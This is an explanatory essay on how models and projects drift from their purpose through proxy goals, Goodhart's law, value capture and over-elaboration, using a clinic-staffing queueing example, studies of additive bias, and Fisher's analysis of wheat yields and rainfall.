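# How models and projects lose their purpose: proxy goals, over-elaboration and Goodhart's law

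## What a model is for, and what losing its purpose means

A model is a simplified stand-in for some part of the world that people use to answer questions about it. Street maps, sets of equations for the economy, and laboratory mice used to test drugs are all models. A model's purpose is the question people build it to answer. The purpose of any other activity is the reason people begin it. A school, for example, sets exams to find out what its pupils know.

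Models and activities can lose their purpose. People start out wanting an answer, then adopt a stand-in that is easier to see or measure, such as how realistic the model looks, how closely it fits past data or how large it is. Eventually they pursue the stand-in instead of the answer. Statisticians, accountants, sociologists and philosophers have all described versions of this, mostly using their own terms for it.

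### Models answer somebody's question

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky defined an object A* as a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions B has about A. Minsky held that the relation always has three members, and that leaving out B's intentions leads to circular definitions or vague talk of "essential features". B considers A* a good model if the answers B gets from it mostly match those B would get from A on the questions important to B. Whether a street map is a good model of a city therefore depends on whether someone wants to walk across the city or lay sewers under it.

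John Sterman, who builds simulation models of firms and economies at MIT, argued in *A Skeptic's Guide to Computer Models* (1985) that a modeller should model a problem and never a whole system. He called purpose a "logical knife" because the modeller can use it to decide what to cut. Someone who wants to know how to stabilise the business cycle can leave out long-term population growth and resource depletion. Someone studying the move from oil to other energy sources can leave out short-term swings in unemployment and inventories. A "comprehensive" model of the economy has to keep all of these, because nobody has said which question it is for. It grows so big that neither its builders nor its readers can examine its assumptions, and its validity becomes "largely a matter of faith".

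The rule is older than Sterman's paper. Keating (1999), in *Issues to Consider While Developing a System Dynamics Model*, quotes Richardson and Pugh's 1981 version, "One models problems not systems". Keating also quotes Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, who held that without a purpose nobody can say which components of a system matter or where the system ends.

Philosophers of science use the same idea to evaluate models. The adequacy-for-purpose view, which Wendy Parker has done much to develop, judges a model by whether it can do its particular job rather than by its overall likeness to the world. Parker distinguishes success in a single use from reliability across a type of use. A storm-surge model that gets one hurricane right is adequate in the first sense, but forecasters want a model that is adequate in the second. A model must also suit its user, the method and the circumstances,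 as well as the thing modelled. Extremely accurate equations can fail as an explanation if no reader can find the explanation in them. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so for some other variables.

One objection is that scientists sometimes want an accurate picture for its own sake. Parker accepts this and replies that accurate representation can itself be the purpose against which they judge the model. So realism is a stand-in only when somebody wants it to help answer another question. Wallis (2026) raises a newer objection in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, using a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a useful standard when one group generates the data and another uses it. That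 limit seems right, because somebody has to know the question before anybody can judge adequacy for it.

### A clinic, a queue and a second nurse

Suppose a clinic with one nurse wants to keep its average wait under 10 minutes and asks a modeller whether to hire a second. Patients arrive at random, 10 an hour on average, and a nurse can serve 12 an hour. Queues still form because arrivals bunch together, some visits run long, and the nurse cannot use idle time from a quiet spell to see patients in the next busy one.

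Queueing theory has formulas for this, and Ledder (2019), in *Introduction to Queueing Theory*, derives the ones needed here. They assume that the gaps between arrivals and the lengths of visits both follow the exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. Write λ for the arrival rate, μ for the rate at which one nurse serves, and ρ for the share of total capacity in use. With one nurse, ρ = λ/μ = 10/12, and the average number of people in the queue is

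Lq = ρ² / (1 − ρ) = 4.17

Dividing by the arrival rate turns the length of the queue into a wait: 4.17/10 of an hour, or 25 minutes. With two nurses, ρ = 10/24 and the formula changes to

Lq = 2ρ³ / (1 − ρ²) = 0.175

which works out at a wait of just over one minute. If the clinic means what it says about 10 minutes, it should hire.

The formula may seem too crude to trust, because its exponential distribution makes the very shortest visits the most common, which is odd for a clinic. Ledder recommends comparing the final results under the simple assumption and the realistic one, and keeping the simple one only if the results differ little. At the opposite extreme, where every visit lasts exactly five minutes, the one-nurse wait halves to 12.5 minutes and still misses the target. The formulas also describe a long-run average, whereas a clinic opens empty each morning. Early patients will therefore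 wait less than 25 minutes, but one nurse would still miss the target over a full day. One nurse can meet the target only if arrivals fall to 8 an hour, while two can meet it until arrivals reach almost 20, so the advice would stand even if the clinic had miscounted its patients quite badly.

The modeller keeps adding detail anyway. Patients who cannot find a parking space arrive late, so the modeller adds a car park. The modeller then adds weather, because rain keeps some people at home, and age groups, because older patients take longer to see. The modeller judges each addition by whether it brings the model's waiting times closer to the clinic's recorded ones, and keeps those that do. Each step is defensible on its own, but this is the sort of over-elaboration that the statistician George Box warned against, and the manager still has no answer about the nurse.

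Even a close match to the recorded waits also tests the model under the wrong conditions, because they all come from a clinic with one nurse and the question concerns a clinic with two. Sterman's 1985 paper describes a similar case. In 1979 analysts used the DRI model, a large commercial model of the American economy, to test ways of ending oil imports. In the model, a 10 percent rise in the oil price cut demand by only 2 percent, even in the long run. Halving consumption therefore required a price of $800 a barrel, at which the remaining half would have cost more than the country's entire national product. Economists in that tradition judged equations by their fit to past data, which included no price near $800. Testing the model on one extreme case would have exposed the problem.

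In a later lecture, *All models are wrong*, Sterman (2002) complained that many modellers concentrate too much on reproducing history. He thought that models rarely fail because they fit past data too loosely, and that more often nobody asked whether the model suited its purpose, or the modeller drew its boundary too narrowly. This is an experienced practitioner's opinion, and Sterman gives no count of failures to support it. He still wanted modellers to use data, and in the same lecture called ignoring numerical evidence "sloppy and lazy".

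Weil (1983), writing in *What is an Adequate Model?* after nearly twenty years as a consultant, made a similar argument for a more commercial reason. Weil rejected treating correlation with history as a score to maximise, and used a test from decision theory instead. Better information is worth whatever it adds to the decision, and past some point, which the clinic passed on the first afternoon, it adds too little to pay for. Yet Weil still wanted historically accurate models, partly because managers will not act on a model they do not believe, and concluded that successful models are persuasive ones. Sterman disagrees sharply and would ban the phrase "getting client buy-in" from the profession. It is easy to see whether a client has been persuaded, so modellers may be tempted to aim for that instead of being right.

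### Goals, proxies and two different failures

In the clinic, the goal is short waits. The model's match with recorded waits is a proxy, which is something easier to see or measure that a person pursues in place of the goal. A thing has terminal value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having because it leads to something else. Sparing sick people a long wait may have terminal value. The answer about the nurse has instrumental value. So does the fit to past data, though less directly, since a good fit is supposed to make that answer trustworthy. A thing loses its instrumental value when it no longer leads to what it was wanted for, or when the job is done. A modeller who values fit only as an instrument has no reason to improve it once the staffing question is settled.

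Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use the measure as a target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists the familiar examples of pursuing test scores for the sake of education and citation counts for the sake of good research.

People invoke Goodhart's law for two distinct failures. In the first, which Neth calls proxy failure, raising the proxy no longer advances the goal. In the second, a person stops caring about the goal and wants the proxy instead. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this kind of change value capture. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how a simplified version of someone's values, often a number, comes to dominate that person's reasoning. Accounting researchers study a closely related failure called surrogation, which *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic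 Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) defines as managers losing sight of what a measure represents and acting as though it were the thing itself.

American law schools show the first failure without the second. Nguyen draws on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened after the magazine US News and World Report began ranking the schools. Some schools had missions that the ranking formula ignored, such as serving poorer local communities. Schools that kept to such missions fell in the ranking and soon lost donations and applicants, and most schools gave up their missions. Administrators had to chase the ranking even if their own values hadn't changed. They could see the gap between rank and mission, and no doubt many resented it. But most prospective students seemed to care about the ranking directly, and assumed that the point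 was to get into the "best" school on the list.

Conversely, a person can forget the goal without causing harm, as Neth's arithmetic shows. Suppose the true value of a situation is x + 2y, neither x nor y can be negative, and resources limit x + y to 5. Someone who has forgotten x and maximises y will put everything into y, which is also the best possible outcome by the true measure.

Another of Neth's examples uses a different limit: the true value is x + y, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ may not exceed 20. A person who starts with 3 of each and maximises x alone finishes with about 4.25 of x and none of y, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If the person starts with 2 of each, doing the same raises the total from 4 to about 4.25. The person's attitude is the same in all these cases, so whether it does damage depends on the constraints and the starting point.

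Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a step counter for health or happiness, and realized years later that they had forgotten that larger goal. If walking still does them good, their step count is still a good proxy for the goal, but they have stopped caring about the goal itself. In the accounting study *Surrogation*, simply having a measure was enough to lead managers to surrogate, or treat the measure as if it were the goal, although no pay was tied to it.

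A rough way to tell which failure has occurred is to show the person that improving the proxy no longer advances the goal. Someone who still cares about the goal will change course, or at least complain that they can't. Nguyen describes a similar check in a healthy use of a step counter. After a few months, the owner asks whether the walking has left them happier and less stiff, and drops or adjusts the target if it has not.

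What people say about their values is weaker evidence. In what Nguyen calls application capture, a person still describes the goal in the old words but always uses a metric to judge whether they have met it. An academic may sincerely say they love truth, yet judge each article by how often it is cited. The clinic's modeller may well be in this position, and would still tell anyone who asked that the project was about staffing.

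### What losing a purpose is not

People are entitled to change their goals. Nguyen took up rock climbing with the usual aim of advancing up the difficulty scale, noticed that pursuing it was miserable, and chose instead to look for elegant climbs and do them with as much control as possible. The modeller could likewise tell the manager to hire the nurse, then propose a general simulator of patient flow, perhaps including the car park, as a new project with its own questions and budget. This differs from drift because somebody states the new purpose, so other people can judge the work by it or decline to pay for it.

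Sterman notes that a model with a clear purpose can still be incorrect. Suppose the clinic's records counted the nurse's breaks as time with patients, and the true service rate is 15 patients an hour. The wait with one nurse is then 8 minutes, so the advice to hire was wrong, even though the modeller asked the right question throughout.

DICE, William Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy, had a clear purpose, which was to work out the best climate policy. According to Sterman's 2002 lecture, 36 percent of carbon emissions disappeared from the model in its early version, and restoring them raises the warming that a given amount of emissions causes. A later version conserves carbon. An error like this can be corrected in the ordinary way because everyone involved still agrees on what the model is for.

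Some models serve an undeclared purpose very well. Sterman's 1985 paper notes that people have often used models to justify decisions they had already made, or to have something to blame when a forecast goes wrong. A manager who promises somebody the nurse's job and then commissions the study still knows its purpose, which is to justify the promise.

Outright cheating can look like Goodhart's law to people who see only the measurements. Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019) retells the scandal at the Phoenix hospital of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The department had more patients than it could handle, and its hospitals earned bonuses for seeing them promptly. Staff in Phoenix falsified records of how long patients waited. Investigators found similar practices at other veterans' hospitals, and the department's head, Eric Shinseki, resigned. For officials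 who relied on those records, this was a proxy failure, because the recorded wait no longer tracked the real one. The staff who falsified the records knew that patients were still waiting, so they had not mistaken the recorded wait for the real one.

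## How detail builds up until the question is forgotten

The clinic's modeller falsified nothing, but the manager had asked about a second nurse and received a model that simulated the car park. Projects like this tend to go wrong in a recognisable order. The client's question is vague, the modeller builds a first version that works, and somebody wants an addition that nobody has grounds to refuse. After enough additions, the modeller judges progress by how closely the model resembles the real place. Most of the evidence comes from modellers' accounts of their own work, though psychologists have run experiments on the urge to add.

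### A vague question and a first model

In *On Simulation Model Complexity*, Chwif, Barretto and Paul (2000) asked why simulation models kept growing when almost everyone in the field recommended simple ones. They distinguished a model's scope, meaning how much of the world it covers, from its level of detail. Adding the clinic's car park widens the scope, while splitting patients by age raises the level of detail. They identified three non-technical causes of growth, which they attributed to human nature, and four technical ones.

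| Cause | Kind | How it enlarges the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Show off" factor | Non-technical | A complex model impresses managers more than a simple one that does the same job, and makes the modeller's work look harder |
| "Include all" syndrome | Non-technical | Inexperienced modellers, unsure what matters, put in everything they can |
| "Possibility" factor | Non-technical | Computers can now run huge models, so people build them |
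| Poor understanding of the real system | Technical | Modellers build their own misunderstandings into the model as needless complications |
| Poor abstraction | Technical | Modellers copy reality as closely as possible instead of deciding what to leave out |
| Poor coding, or unfamiliar software | Technical | A simple idea turns into a convoluted program |
| Unclear objectives | Technical | Modellers draw the boundary wide, hoping to catch whatever the client really wants |

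Several earlier authors cited by Chwif and colleagues think that unclear objectives contribute most to the build-up of detail. Simul8's *Art of Simulation*, a blog by a company that sells simulation software, describes how this can happen. The client treats the simulation as an IT project and tries to list every question anyone might want it to answer. That makes it expensive, so senior managers have to approve it, and the high price leads them to ask whether it could also cover the paint department and dispatch. This is a vendor's anecdote, but each person in it behaves reasonably.

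Chwif and colleagues had little evidence for their list. They gave 17 people, some with less than a year's experience of simulation and some with more than five, a written description of three machines in a row, with unlimited room for parts to wait between them. They asked each person to diagram a model for finding out how busy the middle machine was. All 17 drew all three machines, but the third is unnecessary because it cannot delay the second when finished parts can always wait between them. If the first machine releases a part every six minutes on average and the second takes four minutes per part, the second is busy two-thirds of the time, however slow the third is.

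Chwif and colleagues concluded that modellers tend to copy a system's structure instead of asking what the objective requires, but conceded that 17 people were too few to settle the matter statistically. Another weakness is that they asked for a "communicative" model, and anyone explaining a production line to someone else has a good reason to draw all of it. The experts also included the third machine, which fits poorly with the idea that including everything is mainly a beginner's mistake.

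They also mention two comparisons from their earlier work. In one, a simplified model gave statistically equivalent results and ran eight times faster. In the other, studying a system took 17 hours with a simple model and 39 with a complex one. These comparisons show how much time excess detail can take, but not why people add it.

*Concepts of Simulation Model Size and Complexity* (Ahmed, Shah and Umar, 2016) reports interviews with 20 expert modellers in five countries, none of whom directly mentioned any of the three non-technical causes. Experts may be mostly free of them, but few people would tell an interviewer that they had complicated a model to show off. The study did not explore how clients or budgets affect a model's size, so the Simul8 story remains largely untested.

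### The urge to add

In experiments published in *Nature* in 2021, Gabrielle Adams and colleagues at the University of Virginia found that people who want to improve something often do not think of taking anything away. This points to a more ordinary cause of excess detail than vanity.

According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, the team first gave 1,585 people eight puzzles and problems that could be solved by adding or removing things. One task was to make a grid pattern symmetrical by filling in squares or clearing them. Of the 94 people who completed it, 73 added squares, 18 removed some, and 3 rearranged them without changing the number. The researchers also found a case outside the laboratory, which Meyvis and Yoon mention in a commentary on the work. A new university president had asked for ideas for changing the institution, and Adams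 told UVA Today's *New UVA Study Finds That Less Is More* that the suggestions included eight additions for every subtraction.

People may add because they prefer adding, or because removal never occurs to them. To separate these explanations, researchers offered 197 people on a university quad a dollar to stabilise a Lego roof above a small figure. The roof rested on a single block at one corner of a wide pillar. Participants could add supports, or remove the block so that the roof sat flat on the pillar. The researchers told 98 of them only that each added piece cost 10 cents, and 40 removed the block. They also told the other 99 that removing pieces was free, and 60 removed it.

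When the researchers quizzed them, both groups knew that removal was free, so the reminder probably worked by bringing the option to mind rather than by giving people new information. Other experiments in the series support this. People were more likely to find a better solution by subtracting after three practice rounds, and less likely to subtract when they were distracted.

Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021) objected in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions* that the instructions may have produced part of the effect. The original researchers always put "add" before "subtract", and told the control groups what adding cost without mentioning removal. The Lego figure may also have drawn attention to the front of the tower, where people could only add. Fischer and colleagues still found it intriguing that so many different tasks produced similar results.

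Later studies have given mixed results. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, lists a 2022 study by Fillon and colleagues as a successful replication, with 1,155 additive ideas against 297 subtractive ones. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) found weaker evidence of the bias among 58 adults in Sweden and the United States. On neutral grids, the adults added and removed about equally. In the Lego task, a bias towards adding appeared only if the researchers counted people who did both along with those who only added. Changing the order of "add" and "take away" in the instructions made no difference, which weakens one of Fischer's objections, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest effect. Children aged nine and ten added more than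 adults on the grids, and Swedes were more likely than Americans to subtract, though not on every pattern.

The largest recent test, and the most relevant to modelling, is *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026), which reports two studies with 1,339 people in total. Participants added in 57 percent of cases in the first study and 54 percent in the second, a much weaker tendency than in the original grid task. On the second study's grids, 69 percent added when adding and removing took equally few moves, but only 40 percent did when removing took fewer. The researchers had to discard more than half of the answers to the grid tasks, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

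If people remove things once they can see that doing so helps, modellers may leave in unnecessary detail because they seldom see the benefit of removing it. Nobody knows what the clinic's model would predict without the car park until somebody removes the car park and runs the model again, and nobody has asked for that.

The wording of the request may matter too. In the second study's other task, editing a summary of a newspaper article, 48 percent of people made the text longer when told to "change" it, and 63 percent did when told to "improve" it. The first study used the positive word less often and found no reliable effect on people. A client who asks for an improved model may get a bigger one without wanting it.

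Uhler and colleagues list computer models with ever more parameters as a possible consequence of the bias, but the experiments did not involve building models. The tasks were also short, and participants had no colleagues to please. The pressure to add is probably stronger in real organisations. Adams suggested that people can show their contribution more easily by adding something. Hal Arkes, a psychologist who did not take part in the research, told Science News that leaders who add people and money make friends, while cuts have "serious downsides". For example, a modeller who removes the paint department from a simulation will have to justify the decision to that department.

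### For want of a nail

A well-known proverb seems to show that modellers have no good reason to resist the urge to add detail. For want of a nail, a shoe is lost, then the horse, the rider, the message, the battle and finally the kingdom. In *Sic Semper Simulation*, Page, Thompson and Koehler (2021) imagine a consultant who takes the proverb seriously while building a model of a kingdom. The consultant models nails and shoes, but the horse fails for lack of oats. Once the model includes horses' diets, the rider falls for lack of vertigo medication. The consultant adds illness and injury, and the army wins the battle but harms the citizens so badly that the kingdom falls for lack of a tax base. The consultant then gives up.

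The consultant's reasoning is hard to fault at any single step, but nobody can include every detail, and the reasoning can't be used to choose which to include first. Any detail might decide the outcome, nobody can be sure beforehand which one will, and a model that lacks the decisive detail will give the wrong answer, so including them all seems safest. The same reasoning applies equally to the car park, the weather and the nurse's shoes.

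The proverb also gets much of its force from hindsight, because it traces a kingdom's fall back to a nail. If someone instead followed every nail that horses lose in a year, nearly all would lead to nothing worse than a lost shoe and an hour at the blacksmith's.

More importantly, the proverb leaves out the king's decision. Suppose one messenger in ten fails to arrive, and the king is deciding whether to send a second rider with the same message. If the two riders fail independently, both will fail only one time in a hundred. The king needs to know the failure rate to make this decision, but not whether nails, oats or dizziness caused the failures. Nails matter if he is choosing between blacksmiths. They also matter if one bad blacksmith shod both horses, because then the riders' failures aren't independent and both will fail more often than one time in a hundred.

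Like Sterman, Page and colleagues conclude that a model's purpose determines what to cut. They add that the level of detail need not be uniform. If a question about a whole military campaign depends on communications, a model can represent the communications in detail and the armies coarsely.

Leaving things out can still be risky. Page and colleagues quote a 1959 paper by Conway, Johnson and Maxwell, which pointed out that a modeller must already know a good deal about a system to judge which parts are expendable. Page and colleagues also describe simplified computer-network models that worked well in light traffic but overestimated performance by as much as 50 percent in heavy traffic. A modeller therefore has to check that omissions are safe under the conditions the question covers. In the clinic, the car park matters only if it could bring the average wait with one nurse down from 25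 minutes to under 10, or push the wait with two nurses above 10. It is hard to think of a parking problem that would do either.

A modeller with a vague question has no such test. Limiting the model's size instead is difficult, because nobody agrees on how to measure it. When Ahmed and colleagues asked their 20 experts about the size of their models, most had apparently never thought about it. Some suggested counting variables, blocks or lines of code, others went by development time, and one consultant replied, "I measure in dollars". A budget limits size to some extent, but it doesn't help the modeller decide whether to spend the next week modelling the car park or the nurse.

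### Realism becomes the score

The modeller still needs a way to tell whether the week went well. Resemblance to the real clinic is a convenient measure because anyone can see it. The manager can watch the animated patients looking for parking spaces and recognise the place.

Chwif and colleagues give an example from factory simulation. A modeller can represent a forklift truck moving goods using only a distribution of journey times. If the client wants to watch the truck move, the modeller has to build its whole route. The route makes the model easier to follow and believe, which has some value, but it may add nothing to the answer. Chwif and colleagues argue that a model need not be close to reality as long as its results are.

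Other practitioners make similar complaints. INFORMS's *Simulation Sins* (2009) lists seven common mistakes, the first of which is focusing on the model more than the problem. It describes modellers so absorbed in building something elegant that they miss the client's problem. Salt (2008), in *The seven habits of highly defective simulation projects*, drew on twenty years of making mistakes in the field and began the list with "trifle-worship". A conference panel, Van der Zee, Tako and colleagues (2018), said that modellers commonly go wrong by assuming that detail is inherently good because it increases realism. The panel took this point from Chwif and colleagues, who relied on an earlier address by Salt, so it is not independent support for Salt's view. The complaint is plausible and widely shared, but nobody seems to have counted how often it is true.

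Detail is also much easier to add than to remove. Chwif and colleagues warn that simplifying a finished model can take more effort than it is worth, and they quote Salt's remark that people find it harder to admit the failure of a million-dollar system than of a thousand-dollar one. By the time the model is finished, the modeller may sincerely believe that the job is to make it realistic. This shift is similar to surrogation, which accounting researchers study.

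### Box and the open loop

In *Science and Statistics* (1976), George Box argued that people learn by going back and forth between theory and practice. A scientist forms a tentative theory from the facts, works out what it implies, and revises it when further facts don't match. Since all models are wrong, nobody can make one correct by elaborating it, and Box considered over-elaboration a frequent mark of mediocre work. He thought scientists should look for a model's important errors and not worry about minor ones while important ones remain.

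The comparison with recorded waits is in a sense such a loop, as the clinic's modeller might object, but it never leads back to the practical question about the nurse.

Box named two maladies that follow when theory and practice stop informing each other. In "cookbookery", people force every problem into one or two routine techniques, with little thought for what the investigation is meant to find out or whether the technique's assumptions hold. In "mathematistry", they develop theory for its own sake. Because the theory rarely meets practice, they tend to redefine the problem instead of solving it. They usually started with a real scientific problem but lost sight of it long ago.

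Box's example of mathematistry was distribution-free tests. Scientists often use the t-test to check whether two groups differ on average. It assumes that the measurements follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and are independent of each other. Real measurements may break both assumptions. Statisticians put great effort into developing tests that do not require a particular distribution, many of which replace the measurements with their ranks. But the t-test usually works fairly well even when the measurements are not normal. Dependence between measurements does far more harm, and the rank tests also assume independence.

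Suppose the clinic times ten patients in a row under its old routine and the next ten under a new one that makes no difference. Neighbouring patients' waits have a correlation of 0.4, perhaps because a long visit delays both, and all other pairs of waits are uncorrelated. The variance of the difference between the two averages is then about 1.8 times the t-test's estimate, so a test designed to give a false alarm 5 times in 100 gives one about 14 times in 100. Switching to a rank-based test barely helps, because the ranks of neighbouring patients' waits still have a correlation of about 0.38 if the waits are normally distributed.

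The statistician R. A. Fisher had already found a better remedy in assigning the routines to patients at random. This spreads the dependence across both groups and makes either test largely reliable. The scientist had needed a trustworthy comparison, but much of the theoretical work answered a narrower question about the shape of a distribution.

Rank tests are useful when, for instance, a few measurements are far larger than the rest, because they often detect a true difference that the t-test misses. So the theory had some value, but in this example it did not address the more serious threat to the comparison.

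Box argued that mathematistry does harm in two ways. Researchers in fields such as psychology, education and engineering sometimes take the theory seriously. They are overawed by mathematics they do not understand, so they distrust their own common sense and adopt unsuitable methods. He thought the effect on training was worse. Research money was plentiful, and teachers of statistics aimed above all to produce more teachers of statistics. Whole generations could therefore pass through the subject without any practical experience, even though there was a severe shortage of statisticians who could deal with real problems.

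Box was still making this complaint twenty years later in *Scientific Statistics, Teaching, Learning and the Computer* (1996), where he added that the preference for proving theorems had affected who received tenure and grants. If that is right, individual statisticians could not easily close the loop between theory and practice by themselves, because the people who decided their careers rewarded proving theorems instead.

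## When added detail improves a model and when it makes it worse

Elaborating a model can make it less wrong, though Box was right that it can't make a wrong model correct. Added detail improves predictions only when it removes more error than it introduces. If rain keeps some patients at home, an attendance forecast that ignores the weather will be too high on wet days, and adding rain to the model removes that error. But the modeller has to estimate the effect of rain from limited records, and any mistake in the estimate adds a new error to the forecast.

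### Two ways to be wrong about rain

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts, as Shmueli (2010) explains in *To Explain or to Predict?*:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that no model could predict. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form, for instance by leaving out something that matters. Variance measures how much the prediction would change if the modeller collected a different sample of the same size. An extra input usually lowers the bias and raises the variance.

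Suppose the clinic sees 80 patients on an average day. If they arrive at random, the daily number has a variance of about 80, which is the noise. Half the days are wet, and the true averages are 79 patients on wet days and 81 on dry ones. A modeller who ignores rain uses the average of n days of records as the forecast. On average, that forecast is one patient too high on wet days and one too low on dry days, so its squared bias is 1. Its variance is 80/n. A modeller who includes rain uses separate averages for wet and dry days. This removes the bias, but each average comes from half as many days, so the forecast's variance doubles to 160/n.

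| Days of records | Expected squared error, ignoring rain | Expected squared error, including rain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 + 1 + 2 = 83 | 80 + 0 + 4 = 84 |
| 80 | 80 + 1 + 1 = 82 | 80 + 0 + 2 = 82 |
| 400 | 80 + 1 + 0.2 = 81.2 | 80 + 0 + 0.4 = 80.4 |

With 40 days of records, the modeller forecasts better by leaving out a real effect. Shmueli gives a general condition for when this happens in regression models, which implies that leaving out a single input improves prediction if its true effect is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. This is most likely when the data are noisy, the effect or the sample is small, or the input is closely correlated with others in the model.

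The differences in the table are tiny compared with the noise. One unnecessary input rarely does much harm, but the errors add up. Twenty useless inputs estimated from 40 days of records would add at least 40 to the expected squared error, half the size of the noise.

### Fisher's wheat

R. A. Fisher faced an extreme version of this problem in the 1920s at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, as Box recounted in his 1976 paper. Fisher wanted to know how the weather affected wheat yields, and had 60 usable years of data. The weather records covered rainfall, several kinds of temperature, sunshine and wind. Five such quantities, taken monthly, give 60 predictors, one for every harvest. An equation with at least as many adjustable numbers as harvests can nearly always match every yield. Fisher (1925) pointed out in *The influence of rainfall on the yield of wheat at Rothamsted*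 that even if someone replaced the yields with random numbers, they could express those numbers "with perfect accuracy" in terms of the weather.

Using fewer predictors weakens the illusion without removing it. R-squared is the share of the variation in yields that a fitted equation reproduces. Fisher showed that if yields have nothing to do with the weather, k predictors and n years will still produce an average R-squared of

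k / (n − 1)

because random variation spreads evenly over n − 1 independent directions, and the equation can capture k of them. Twelve monthly rainfall figures would therefore appear to explain 12/59, or about 20 percent, of the variation in pure noise, and six predictors about 10 percent. In ordinary regression, adding a predictor never lowers R-squared. Fit to past data is thus a proxy that a modeller can raise by adding almost anything.

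Extra predictors are much more likely to mislead when the record is short. A 1910 study of sugar in Mauritius concluded that weather records could predict the yield to within about 1 percent, but it seems to have covered only 13 harvests. Fisher calculated that 13 harvests unrelated to the weather would still show a multiple correlation above 0.9, high enough to impress almost anyone, about once in 180 tries with four predictors, once in 20 with six, and almost once in four with eight.

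Fisher thought choosing predictors after looking at the crop figures was "still more insidious". In 1905 Napier Shaw had reported that good wheat years in eastern England tended to follow dry autumns, with a correlation of −0.63 over 20 years. Two unrelated quantities would show a correlation that strong about three times in a thousand. But Shaw had picked autumn rainfall from a table of at least 36 weather quantities, so the chance that at least one would correlate that strongly by luck was about one in nine. The clinic's modeller took the same risk by trying the car park, the weather and the patients' ages and keeping whatever improved the match.

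Fisher kept the detail in the rainfall records but limited what his equation was free to fit. Because rain in England comes in short spells, he divided each year into 61 periods of six days. He could not have estimated 61 separate effects from 60 harvests, but an inch of rain should do about the same good or harm one week as the next. He therefore assumed that the effect followed a smooth curve through the year, which he could describe with only six adjustable numbers.

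He then subtracted what chance would supply. After Fisher had dropped unsuitable years and removed slow changes in the yields, 54 independent pieces of information remained, so six predictors would fit about 11 percent of the variation by luck alone. Fisher estimated the true share as

1 − (54/48)(1 − R²)

On the plot where rain seemed to matter least, correction reduced R-squared from 0.21 to 0.11, so about half of the apparent relationship was no more than chance would produce. On the plot where rain seemed to matter most, R-squared fell only from 0.47 to 0.40.

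### Models with no harvest to check

Fisher could compare the equation with real harvests, but people who model how a new epidemic will spread, or how much radioactivity a waste store might leak, often have no such data. *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, 2022) examines what extra detail does to such models.

The number of inputs is a poor guide to a model's complexity, because many may hardly affect the result. Puy and colleagues instead calculated the model's effective dimension, a term they use for two different numbers. One is the number of inputs that noticeably affect the result. The other is the size of the largest group of inputs whose joint effect matters beyond what they do separately or in smaller groups.

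For example, suppose a model multiplies a country's irrigated area by the depth of water its crops need. Each input has a standard deviation of 30 percent of its average, and their errors are unrelated. The product then has a standard deviation of about 43 percent of its average. Uncertainty about the area and uncertainty about the depth each account for 48 percent of the variance. The remaining 4 percent comes from their interaction, because an error in one input changes the product more when the other is large. Both inputs matter, and so does their interaction, so the effective dimension is two in both senses.

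To find these numbers for larger models, Puy and colleagues gave every uncertain input a probability distribution and ran the model on many combinations of values. They used Sobol' indices, a standard technique, to divide the variance of the results among single inputs, pairs, triples and so on. They counted an input as influential if it explained more than 5 percent of the variance, alone or in combination. For the group size, they took the smallest size that brought the total variance explained to 99 percent.

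They first generated more than two million artificial models by randomly combining 13 common mathematical shapes. The results tended to spread more widely as the models gained more inputs and larger groups of interacting inputs. Interactions mattered more than the number of inputs. Adding inputs alone did not always widen the spread, but adding interactions to models with 15 inputs did.

The researchers then tested real models. One tracks radioactive material from a waste store into a surrounding buffer, through the ground, and into people and animals who drink contaminated water. The number of influential inputs rose from one at the store to two at the buffer, five in the ground and six in the final stage, and the spread of results grew most between the buffer and the ground. Of three Covid-19 models, the most detailed generally gave the widest spread, though adding vaccination to the simplest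 made almost no difference.

Puy and Saltelli (2022), in *Mind the hubris in mathematical modeling*, explain why interactions between inputs quickly become too numerous to manage. With k inputs there are 2ᵏ − k − 1 possible interactions, which is 4 for three inputs and 1,013 for ten. Trying ten values of every input in all combinations takes 1,000 runs with three inputs and 10 billion with ten. Sampling methods need far fewer runs, but still too many for a model that takes days to run once. Its builders may therefore publish a precise-looking answer without knowing how uncertain it is.

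All of this concerns the spread of a model's results, which is different from their error. A model that always gives the same answer has no spread, but that answer may be far from the truth. Puy and colleagues had no real outcomes to compare with the results, so they could measure something like the variance in Shmueli's formula but not the bias.

Their own test used an irrigation formula that needs an estimate of how much water a reference crop, such as grass, loses to the air. There are about 50 equations for estimating this, and two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. The results spread fairly narrowly when the researchers used either equation alone, but much more widely when they let a random draw choose between the two. Since there is no agreement on which equation is best, the wider spread better reflected what was known. *Energy systems models are diagnostic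 tools, not projection machines* (2026) makes the related point that combining a model's variables can make its uncertainty easier to explore but does not change how uncertain the system itself is.

The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that extra detail will make an estimate more precise, but it can't show that simpler models are closer to the truth. An article in The Conversation about the research goes further by putting the burden of proof on modellers who argue that detail can make estimates more accurate. That seems fair when a modeller wants to add a compartment without data for it, but it is less fair when the modeller is correcting a known omission, such as the carbon missing from the early version of DICE.

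### One input in place of eight models

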